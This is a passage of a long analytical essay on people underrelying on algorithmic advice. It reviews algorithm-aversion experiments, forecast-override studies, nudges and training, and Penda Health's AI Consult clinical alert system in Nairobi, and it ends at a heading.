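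In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average. When people could not change its predictions, 51 per cent chose it, and when they could change each one by up to 50 bikes, 74 per cent did. Average error was 128 bikes for people who could make no changes, 110 for those who could make limited changes, and 100 for those who could use the predictions freely. Even the best group would have done better by copying the model. Still, 68 people beat it, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Some were probably lucky, since each made only 20 predictions, but others may have spotted real mistakes by the model.

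The same experiment tested whether an explanation would help by showing half of the participants graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and the other variables. Of the people who had to decide whether to use the model, 64 per cent of those who saw the graphs chose it, against 60 per cent of those who did not. Average errors were 109 bikes with the graphs and 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect such a small effect on accuracy. Explanations may therefore help a little. But these graphs showed how the model worked in general, and a user deciding whether to change one prediction needs to know when the model goes wrong.

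### A courtesy or a concession

The option to adjust a forecast is not evidence that the model is good, since a vendor could add it to a much worse one. But unlike a reassuring badge, it gives users something they can do. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the algorithm forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose an algorithm for their next forecasts.

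Letting users modify a model's forecasts can be defended as respect for their judgment. People who have to answer for a forecast reasonably dislike committing to numbers they may later believe are wrong. In a supplementary experiment, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so this dislike is not limited to forecasts made by machines. The researchers were open about the terms. Before choosing, participants had to type out a sentence stating how far they could change the model's forecasts.

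Respect is harder to see in the two-percentile limit. A change of two percentiles can do very little to correct a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles, yet offering it raised use of the model from 47 to 68 per cent. People hardly cared whether they could move a forecast by two percentiles or ten, so they seem to have wanted some say in the forecast, however small, rather than the power to correct errors. A designer who knows this can give users almost no control and still get nearly as much compliance as real control would have produced. Dietvorst and colleagues recommend the approach to organisations that would benefit from "persuading their customers to use algorithms".

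Which description fits a product depends on whether the control is real and whether the designer says what it is for. For the control to be real, the user's change must reach the final decision and be large enough to fix the kind of error she might notice. A slider that the software ignores is deceptive, and one limited to two percentiles is nearly cosmetic, even though it did affect participants' pay. To disclose the purpose, a company could tell its planners: "People who can change the forecast are more willing to use it, so you may change it by 2 per cent, and we will show you each month whether your changes helped." Planners who accept the forecast on those terms have not been manipulated, but a feature that works only while its purpose is hidden does manipulate its users. The participants knew the limits but not the purpose, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect would survive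 disclosure.

### Overrides at work

Unlike the participants in these experiments, planners in a company often have information that the model lacks. They may know that a promotion starts next week or that a large customer is about to leave, which are business equivalents of Meehl's broken leg. Control over the forecast can therefore have a value for them that it could not have in the laboratory.

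In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners adjusted the output of forecasting software. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because planners made them for a definite reason, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Raising a forecast was also less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

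In a field experiment published in 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha studied merchants at a car parts retailer who could override a tool that recommended which products to stock. The merchants' overrides lowered profits overall but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. This makes sense if the tool learned from past sales, because those are a poor guide to future sales of a growing product.

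These results count against using the two-percentile remedy as a workplace rule. A tight limit on the size of changes would permit the small adjustments that did harm in Fildes's companies and forbid the large ones that helped. The limit might still help where planners would otherwise ignore the software. Where they already use it, a company would probably do better to allow changes of any size, ask for the reason for each, and record which reasons turn out to be good.

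### How general the aversion is

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, an effect they called *algorithm appreciation*. The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. The laypeople's preference is consistent with the admissions experiment, where most participants also preferred the model until they saw it make mistakes.

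*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) appears to show a much broader aversion in a military experiment. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They counted a switch to a wrong AI answer as automation bias and a failure to switch after correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. By this count, aversion occurred in 45.1 per cent of the public's trials and 44.4 per cent of the cadets', and automation bias in 9.0 and 3.9 per cent respectively.

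These figures are shares of all the trials counted, including those with wrong advice, so they do not mean that people rejected 45 per cent of the correct advice. They also seem to include people who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues say that they looked at advice that contradicted the participant, but they count 516 trials, which is nearly all the easier trials with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier trials, and four-ninths of trials had AI advice, which makes about 520. The cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of the 229 cases of "aversion", the cadet was probably right from the start.

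Even without this problem, people who keep their answer don't necessarily distrust algorithms. They may only be confident in the answer, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. A better test is whether people treat a human adviser differently, and neither group showed a significant difference between how often they switched for the AI and for the analyst. Evidence did matter to the cadets, who switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. The public made no such distinction.

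Aversion can also develop while people use a system. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision and gave the other group no advice on two of the first six. All the advice was sound, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. The researchers then measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions, when everybody received it. The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest accepted it 38 per cent of the time if the AI had always advised them and 53 per cent if it had sometimes given no advice. Everyone else accepted it 73 and 68 per cent of the time respectively, a difference that could be chance.

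The silences seem to have prevented a decline. On questions that the self-rated experts had first got wrong, their acceptance of constant advice fell from 57 to 41 per cent over the session, though no bad advice had given them a reason to trust it less. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to repeatedly weigh someone else's opinion. That may be part of the explanation, but the burden people reported accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Few researchers have looked for changes like this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how users' behaviour changes over repeated use.

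The abstention experiment raises the same worry as the two-percentile slider. Participants read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial, but the researchers chose at random when it would withhold advice. A system that actually withholds advice when it is likely to be wrong gives users a reason to take its remaining advice more seriously. But a vendor could get the same increase in acceptance by withholding advice at random and giving a false explanation, and users could not easily tell the difference.

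### Whether rejecting the advice is a bias

Someone who rejects advice from a system whose accuracy she has never seen may get worse results, but she isn't necessarily reasoning badly. Vendors praise bad systems as well as good ones, and she may know more about her own record than about the system's. If good evidence exists but she hasn't seen it, the fault lies with whoever failed to show it to her. The all-or-nothing choice in the maths experiments was partly like this. Participants knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles, which sounds like a lot, but they had no comparable figure for themselves.

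The people who saw both records in the 2015 experiments are harder to excuse. Their evidence was thin in the admissions task. At the rates implied by the bonuses, someone who compared 15 forecasts would have seen the model come within five percentiles of the correct answer fewer than three times, and herself about twice. But thin evidence in the model's favour did not justify liking it less than people with no evidence did, unless those who saw the evidence had expected far too much of the model. The evidence was stronger in the airline task, where the model made half as much error as the participants.

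They may also have expected to improve with practice, which a fixed model cannot do. That was a reasonable hope, but human forecasts in the admissions task showed no sign of improvement, with an average error of about 27 percentiles both during practice and afterwards. Some people chose themselves even though they recognised that the model did better on average. They may have enjoyed making the forecasts or wanted to earn the money themselves. Giving up 40 cents for that is not irrational, but a stock planner or a doctor who does the same is usually giving up somebody else's money or health.

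The evidence supports a narrower claim than the phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests. People who watch a model and a person make mistakes tend to hold the mistakes against the model more, even when the person's mistakes are larger. Designers have good reason to correct this bias. The obvious correction is to show people the two records side by side, but Dietvorst and colleagues did that, one forecast at a time, and people still showed the bias. They did not test whether people would choose better after seeing the average error for each, or after a much longer comparison.

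## Prompts and training as remedies for underreliance

Someone who still discounts a model despite good evidence about it may need another kind of help. A designer can prompt her when she has to act (a nudge) or train her to judge when to rely on the model (a boost). Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's health system tested prompts on cancer clinicians, and researchers at Delft University of Technology tested training on people answering logic questions. Neither group set out to make people feel more trust in the system.

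### Reminders for oncologists at Penn Medicine

Most patients with cancer die without a recorded discussion of their outlook and what they want from treatment. One reason is that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an algorithm combined with reminders would increase the number of these *serious illness conversations*. The algorithm used electronic health records to predict each patient's risk of dying within 180 days.

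The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine clinics between June and November 2019. It used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention, but at a randomly assigned time. No clinic had it for the first four weeks, and then two of the eight clinic groups started every four weeks until all had it. This let the researchers compare each clinic with its own earlier results and with clinics that were still waiting.

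Once a clinic started, its clinicians received an email every Thursday showing how many conversations they had recently had and how they compared with their colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week who had the highest predicted risk, leaving out anyone below 10 per cent. On the morning of each appointment, the clinician got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless she had ticked a box to decline it or the patient had recently had one.

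Serious illness conversations took place at 3.6 per cent of high-risk patients' visits before clinicians received nudges triggered by machine learning, and at 15.2 per cent afterwards. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, and found that most of the increase lasted.

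| Visits over 40 weeks | Share with a conversation before | Share with a conversation after |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| High-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |

The longer study also found that, among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4 to 7.5 per cent. Deaths in hospital, intensive care admissions and use of hospices did not change significantly. The fall in late treatment is encouraging but uncertain, because the figure for the control period is based on only 24 treated patients. In addition, every clinic had the intervention after week 16, which left none for comparison, and the last weeks of the study were in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting cancer care.

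The predictions were informative. By the end of the study, 35 per cent of the high-risk patients had died, compared with 3 per cent of the others. But the others, a much larger group, accounted for 44 per cent of all deaths, so a clinician who spoke only to the patients on her list would have missed many who needed a conversation.

Even with the reminders, more than six in seven visits by high-risk patients had no recorded conversation. Underreliance may explain some of this, but clinicians were short of time, some conversations probably went unrecorded, and nobody knows the ideal rate.

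### Separating the prediction from the prompt

Penn changed several things at once, and Manz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which mattered most. Every clinician had completed training in how to hold these conversations at least three months before the trial. For about a year, they had also received weekly emails comparing their numbers with their colleagues', until the intervention replaced those emails. So training and peer comparison, at least in that form, had not been enough.

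Clinicians also held conversations more often with patients whom the algorithm did not flag, even though no reminders concerned them. The rate for these patients rose by about two percentage points, against ten for the high-risk patients, but the two increases were similar in proportion. If the high-risk rate had grown only by the same factor as the rate for the others, it would have reached about 11 per cent, not far short of the actual 13.5. Much of the effect may therefore have come from a general push to hold more conversations, since the counts in the emails included conversations with any patient. Or the lists may have got clinicians into the habit of considering every patient's risk of dying, as Manz and colleagues suggest.

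*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial at Penn that tested peer comparisons separately, with 163 clinicians and 4,450 high-risk patients. All the clinicians got text reminders based on the algorithm's predictions. With reminders alone, 11.2 per cent of patients had a conversation within six months. The rate was 11.5 per cent when clinicians also got peer comparisons, and the same when patients instead got a short questionnaire before the visit. With both additions it was 14.1 per cent, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

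The peer comparisons were therefore probably not the main cause of the first trial's increase, although they may have become less effective for clinicians who had seen them before. The other possible causes are the prediction and the reminder, which always came together. To separate their effects, Penn would have needed one group of clinicians who saw the list but got no texts, and another who got texts about all their patients without any prediction.

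The reminders made clinicians act on the algorithm's predictions without giving them any new reason to believe those predictions. The text messages would have looked the same if the algorithm had been less accurate. They were justified because researchers had validated the algorithm beforehand, and would stop being justified if its accuracy declined. The weekly emails would not have revealed a decline, because they gave the number of conversations clinicians had held but not the number of predictions that had come true.

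### A tutorial on people's own mistakes

Unlike a reminder, training could improve users' judgment. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, started from the idea that people ignore good advice partly because they overrate themselves. They recruited people online to answer difficult four-option logic questions and analysed results from 249 participants. Participants answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They answered six questions, then four, then six more. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six, and after each of those sets participants estimated how many they had got right.

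About half of the participants got the middle four questions as a tutorial. After giving a final answer to each question, they saw the correct answer and, if theirs was wrong, an explanation of why the correct one was better. The rest answered the same four questions without feedback. Some people in each group also saw highlighted phrases that had influenced the AI, but the highlights made no significant difference.

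On the first six questions, people who overrated their score relied on the AI less. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for people who judged their score correctly. The table shows the results for people who misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial.

| | Overrated themselves (50 people): before → after | Underrated themselves (37 people): before → after |
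|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

People who had overrated themselves seemed to get better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, although these gains did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. People who had underrated themselves got significantly worse at both. The tutorial, He and colleagues suggest, taught this second group that they were better than they had thought and also showed them the AI's mistakes, so they came to think themselves superior to it.

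But the same pattern could appear even if the tutorial had no effect. Someone who usually gets three or four questions right will sometimes get five by luck, and she is then likely to have underestimated her score. Her luck will probably be more ordinary on the next six questions, so her score will fall, while people who overestimated a bad score will tend to improve for the same reason. The two groups started 27 percentage points apart and finished four apart, close to the overall average of 57 per cent, as one would expect if luck explained much of the change. The before-and-after results include only people who took the tutorial, so they can't be compared with people who misjudged themselves in the same way but didn't take it.

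Random assignment allows a fairer comparison between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who did not. On the last six questions, they did not differ significantly in accuracy or in any of five measures of reliance. He and colleagues think the benefit to one group and the harm to the other cancelled out. That is possible, but the tutorial may also have had little effect on either group. It didn't change trust, which averaged 3.00 out of 5 before the tutorial and 3.02 after.

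### Feedback after every decision

Four questions give people little to learn from. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments in which people had a series of conversations with an AI assistant. The assistant was helpful for some people, unhelpful for others, and a mixture for the rest, so the researchers could measure acceptance of good and bad advice separately. In the first experiment, participants got feedback after each conversation, and their reliance on the different assistants diverged as the feedback accumulated. The second experiment, with 144 psychology undergraduates, was identical except that it gave no feedback, and participants' reliance did not change systematically for any of the assistants.

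The researchers compared two separate experiments and did not randomly assign people to get feedback, so other differences between the participants may have contributed to the result. Still, the result suggests that using a system a lot does not in itself teach people when to follow it. At work, useful feedback may arrive too late for anyone to connect it with the advice. An oncologist may wait six months to learn whether a prediction of death was right, by which time she has seen hundreds of other patients. Unless the deployer collects the outcomes and shows them to her, she may learn as little about when to follow the system as the students who got no feedback.

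### Comparing nudges and boosts

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff developed the distinction between nudges and boosts in response to governments' enthusiasm for nudging. In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), they stress that a boost improves a person's abilities and lets her decide how to use them, whereas a nudge leaves her abilities unchanged.

One example in *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) is training people to interpret medical tests and symptoms. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have sepsis, 80 per cent of the patients with sepsis and 10 per cent of those without it have certain symptoms. Few people can see from these percentages how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis. The training teaches them to imagine 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of those have the symptoms. Of the other 90, nine have the symptoms. So 8 of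 the 17 patients with the symptoms have sepsis, or 47 per cent. In an earlier study, people who learned this method from a computer program were still doing as well 15 weeks later.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish nudges from boosts by what happens when the intervention stops. If people go back to their old behaviour, the intervention was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour continues, it was more likely a boost. Neither the Penn trials nor the Delft experiment tested this. Penn made its reminders routine, and He and colleagues measured the effects of their tutorial only in the same session. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also say that a nudge can turn into a boost if people repeat the behaviour until it becomes a habit. The extra conversations with unflagged patients may be an early sign of this, but the weekly emails were still encouraging such conversations.

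Boosts also require cooperation, which can be hard to get. The Delft researchers paid their participants and disabled the submit button for 30 seconds on each question, yet 65 of the 314 people they recruited failed at least one attention check. Penn's nudge needed cooperation too, because a clinician who received the text message still had to decide to start a difficult conversation. Automatic pension enrolment, by contrast, gives workers a pension even if they do nothing.

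People have to take part in a boost, so they can see that somebody is trying to teach them something, whereas a nudge can work unnoticed. Clinicians could easily notice the nudge at Penn because they saw the emails, the texts and the box for declining them. But the university's review board had waived the requirement for informed consent, so patients may not have known about it.

The most serious objection to nudges is that the designer has to know what people should do. Herzog and Hertwig consider nudging questionable if people's goals are uncertain or conflict, if it works only while hidden, or if the designer may not be benevolent. The designers at Penn had to know only that a conversation would be worthwhile, which is easier than knowing which treatment a patient should choose. The later trial gave that assumption some support, as 88 per cent of the patients who answered its questionnaire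 wanted "all the details" from their care team. But only about half of the patients sent the questionnaire answered it, and the other 12 per cent of respondents may not have wanted the conversation their doctor was being told to start.

Boosts partly share this problem. To write their tutorial, He and colleagues needed to know the correct answers and what their users were getting wrong. They designed it for people who overestimated their own ability but gave it to everyone, including people who underestimated theirs. A hospital that trains all its doctors to trust their own judgment less could make the same mistake.

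### The case for nudging busy clinicians

Defenders of nudges can point out that clinicians have little time to train and many other demands on their attention. Penn's experience supports them, because its clinicians had already learned to hold these conversations and were still having very few. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff note that some boosts take only minutes or a few hours, but a short course will not remind a busy oncologist that her next patient may be dying. The training may still have been necessary. The first trial excluded clinicians who had not completed it, so the trial cannot show that reminders work without training.

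Another defence is that designers cannot avoid influencing people. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, argue that every choice has to be presented in some way. If Penn sends reminders, it has to decide whether to send them to every clinician who hasn't declined or only to those who ask. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept the point, but reply that no well-meaning designer controls all the settings in which people choose, so people also need skills they can use in other settings. The argument also applies only to decisions that designers have to make, such as the default for reminders. They don't have to add a reassuring badge or a friendly face.

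Penn's reminders worked although clinicians could easily see what they were for, which counts against the common suspicion that a nudge stops working once its purpose is known. No one has shown the same for the two-percentile slider in the forecasting experiments. An open nudge also avoids most of the moral objections to covert influence. Herzog and Hertwig favour a version called *nudge plus*, which tells people about the nudge and encourages them to reflect on it. In one experiment on food delivery, researchers first asked people whether they would pledge to eat more sustainably, then showed them the greenest order as the default. This changed people's intentions more than the other interventions tested, including an ordinary default, although the orders were hypothetical.

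The wider evidence for nudges is mixed. Herzog and Hertwig cite a meta-analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results, but they consider the evidence for defaults solid. A hospital should therefore test its own reminders, as Penn did, rather than assume they will work.

### Training examples that flatter a system

The examples chosen for training can mislead users even when nobody intends it. In the Delft tutorial, the AI was right on two questions out of four, but in the main task it was right on four out of six. Anyone who judged the AI by the tutorial would have thought it worse than it was, which may be one reason some people used it badly afterwards. Choosing so few questions at random would not have solved the problem, because a system that is right two-thirds of the time would get all four right for about one user in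 five.

A vendor has a motive to make the opposite mistake and train users only on cases that its system gets right. Suppose a trainee thinks it equally likely that a system is right 95 per cent of the time or two-thirds of the time, and then sees it get ten cases right in a row. If the cases are a random sample, the probability of this is 0.60 with the better system and 0.017 with the worse one, so she should now be 97 per cent sure that she has the better one. If the vendor picked ten successes, she has learned nothing about which system she has, because the vendor could have found ten with either. The radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment were in a similar position when they saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

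Training like this has the features that are supposed to make a boost respectful. The trainee takes part willingly, she can see it is training, and its effects may last for years. But the training distorts the evidence she uses to judge the system, and it may do more damage than a badge because she will believe she tested the system herself.

Trainers can reasonably choose examples deliberately, because users may need to see more errors than a random sample would contain to learn when to be careful. The trainer should say how she chose the cases and give the system's overall accuracy, preferably on the hospital's own patients. The hospital can check the result by testing staff on new cases with known answers and counting separately how often they accept right and wrong advice. If both rates rise by the same amount, the training has only made staff more likely to accept advice, as a badge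 would, without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

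## Getting clinicians in Nairobi to act on AI alerts

Penn reminded oncologists to start a conversation, which usually does little harm even if the prediction behind the reminder is wrong. An alert to change a diagnosis or prescription needs stronger evidence, because bad advice could injure the patient. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a system of such alerts, AI Consult, and then campaigned to get its clinicians to act on them.

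Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice but are not doctors. They treat everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

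### A button that confident clinicians skipped

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button in the electronic record to get advice. The software then sent their notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits in eight months. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, put the figure at about 60 per cent, perhaps because use kept rising.

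Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5 per cent of the responses they rated. But some told interviewers that they used the tool only for difficult cases. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that a tool that responds only on request will miss clinicians who are too confident to ask. Users also complained that it recommended drugs they could not get in Kenya and wrongly identified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

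Even clinicians who asked the AI for advice often did not act on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the advice button. In 62 per cent of these visits, the clinician changed nothing after receiving the advice. In 362 visits, the AI gave helpful guidance but the clinician kept to a plan that the panel considered risky.

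The panel also judged 115 of the AI's responses (7.8 per cent) potentially harmful. Clinicians at least partly followed the harmful advice in 58 per cent of those cases, but acted on beneficial advice only 22 per cent of the time. Comparing these rates is probably unfair to the clinicians. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could follow such advice by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice required them to change their plans.

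Penda had already audited 100 responses itself and found none harmful. If 7.8 per cent of all responses were harmful, the chance of finding no harmful ones in a random sample of 100 would be about three in 10,000, so the two sets of reviewers must have applied different standards or looked at different kinds of response. Penda's leaders relied on their own audit when they decided to expand the system. On 30 January 2025, the day the new version went live, they advertised for the physicians who would do the larger review.

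### Alerts that clinicians left unresolved

In the second version, GPT-4o automatically checked each part of the record, such as the diagnosis, when the clinician finished it, and a colour appeared on her screen. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant moderate concerns, which she could open or ignore. Red meant a possible danger to the patient and came as a pop-up that she had to acknowledge before going on, though she could leave her decision as it was.

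Penda improved the alerts before asking clinicians to take them more seriously. In early tests, advice arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, when the clinician had already explained her plan and was reluctant to change it. Red alerts about missing history appeared so often that Penda loosened the threshold. Changes like these make alerts more useful, which can increase reliance without any attempt to persuade clinicians.

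The colours were mostly informative. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits that ended with a red alert for treatment, compared with 54 per cent for yellow and 34 per cent for green. Error rates for the choice of tests hardly differed by colour. The green tick was more reassuring than it should have been, since a third of the treatment plans that received it contained an error.

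Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first, both groups finished 35 to 40 per cent of visits with at least one red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound and decided to push clinicians to act on them more often.

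Distrust was only one possible reason for the poor response. Some alerts arrived late because the software was slow, and others failed to appear. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect her medicines. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were.

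### The campaign for uptake

Penda called its campaign "active deployment" and began it on 1 March 2025. It combined several kinds of influence, which raise different objections.

| Kind of influence | What Penda did |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Presented real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved care; explained the tool's strengths and limitations |
| Training | Coached clinicians individually; taught them to write notes during the visit so that alerts came in time |
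| Social pressure | Told each clinician her rate of unresolved red alerts and how she ranked among colleagues; had respected colleagues at each clinic promote the tool and give weekly feedback |
| Incentives | Gave recognition to the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well |

The training is the easiest part to defend. A clinician who learns to write her notes before the patient leaves sees the alert while she can still act on it, and she is just as free to reject it.

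The evidence was genuine, but the cases were all successes, so clinicians could learn little from them about how often the alerts are wrong. Hearing about the tool's limitations would have helped. Korom and colleagues do not describe any session on cases in which a clinician was right to overrule an alert.

The rankings are the most questionable part because clinicians could lower their rate of unresolved alerts without correcting a mistake, either by giving in to a wrong alert or by adding detail to their notes until the red turned to yellow. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If the injections were right, sticking to them made that clinician's ranking worse. Penda's leaders sensibly used the rate to find out why alerts went unresolved, but when they also used it to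 rank people, they were judging clinicians by how far they obeyed the alerts.

The incentives seem to have been mild, since the paper mentions recognition but no payments. But they came from an employer, and a clinician whose branch manager tells her she is in the bottom tenth may take it as a warning rather than as information.

### Results during the campaign

To measure errors, 108 physicians reviewed the written records of 5,666 randomly sampled visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with AI Consult made than colleagues without it.

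| Type of error | Reduction before the campaign | Reduction during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The paper reports 39,849 visits in total (its two groups add up to 39,579), but its headline results, a 16 per cent reduction in diagnostic errors and a 13 per cent reduction in treatment errors, come only from the sampled visits after 1 March. The reductions are substantial, since the published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

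Korom and colleagues take the larger effects after 1 March as evidence that the campaign worked. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed near 40 per cent in the other group, so reliance certainly increased. It is less clear that the campaign caused the fall in errors. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the improvements in diagnosis and treatment between the two periods. Penda also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month, and no group had the improved software without the campaign.

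Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the AI's first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while it stayed between 45 and 50 per cent in the other group. Some clinicians may only have learned what to write to avoid an alert. But the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which suggests some of the improvement was real. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last without the tool, as it should if the alerts had worked as a boost.

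The measured benefit was larger when OpenAI's own models graded the records than when physicians did. In GPT-4.1's grading, treatment errors fell by 21.5 per cent. The paper acknowledges that this may be because a language model had also assessed the notes while clinicians were writing them. Notes written to meet one model's criteria may well score better when another model grades them.

The median visit also took longer, at 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered.

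Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One of the two was about an infant with fever and low oxygen, for whom AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The paper concludes that the safety reports show a need for "improved clinician trust and responsiveness to AI recommendations", but trusting the system more would not have helped in this case if the clinician did not see the alerts.

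### A trial without the campaign

Four days after the first study ended, another team began a trial at all 16 clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They added no incentives or enforcement to promote uptake.

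The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

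The adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group, while another had 90 and 585. The 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures reported by Michigan Public is the adjusted figure.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and chief AI officer of PATH, the health organisation that sponsored the trial, says detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study and kept what they had learned, which would have made the two groups more alike.

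Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 records and tended to rate care higher when clinicians had the AI. The odds of a better rating were 74 per cent higher for the diagnosis and 71 per cent higher for the treatment plan. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the higher ratings may partly reflect its wording rather than better care. More specific checks found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever or in the treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure, although some of these checks involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

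The same panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8 per cent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5 per cent fully, 57.3 per cent partly and 23.2 per cent not at all, and the panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Clinicians had rejected only 232 alerts outright, so they had followed the advice at least partly in at least 484 of those 716 cases. The panel presumably thought that in many of these cases they should have followed more of it.

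These ratings are good evidence of underreliance, with some reservations. The panel worked from records, whereas the clinician may have known that a patient could not pay for a test. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being very useful. Njeri says she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they are seldom wrong.

### Which endpoint justifies a campaign

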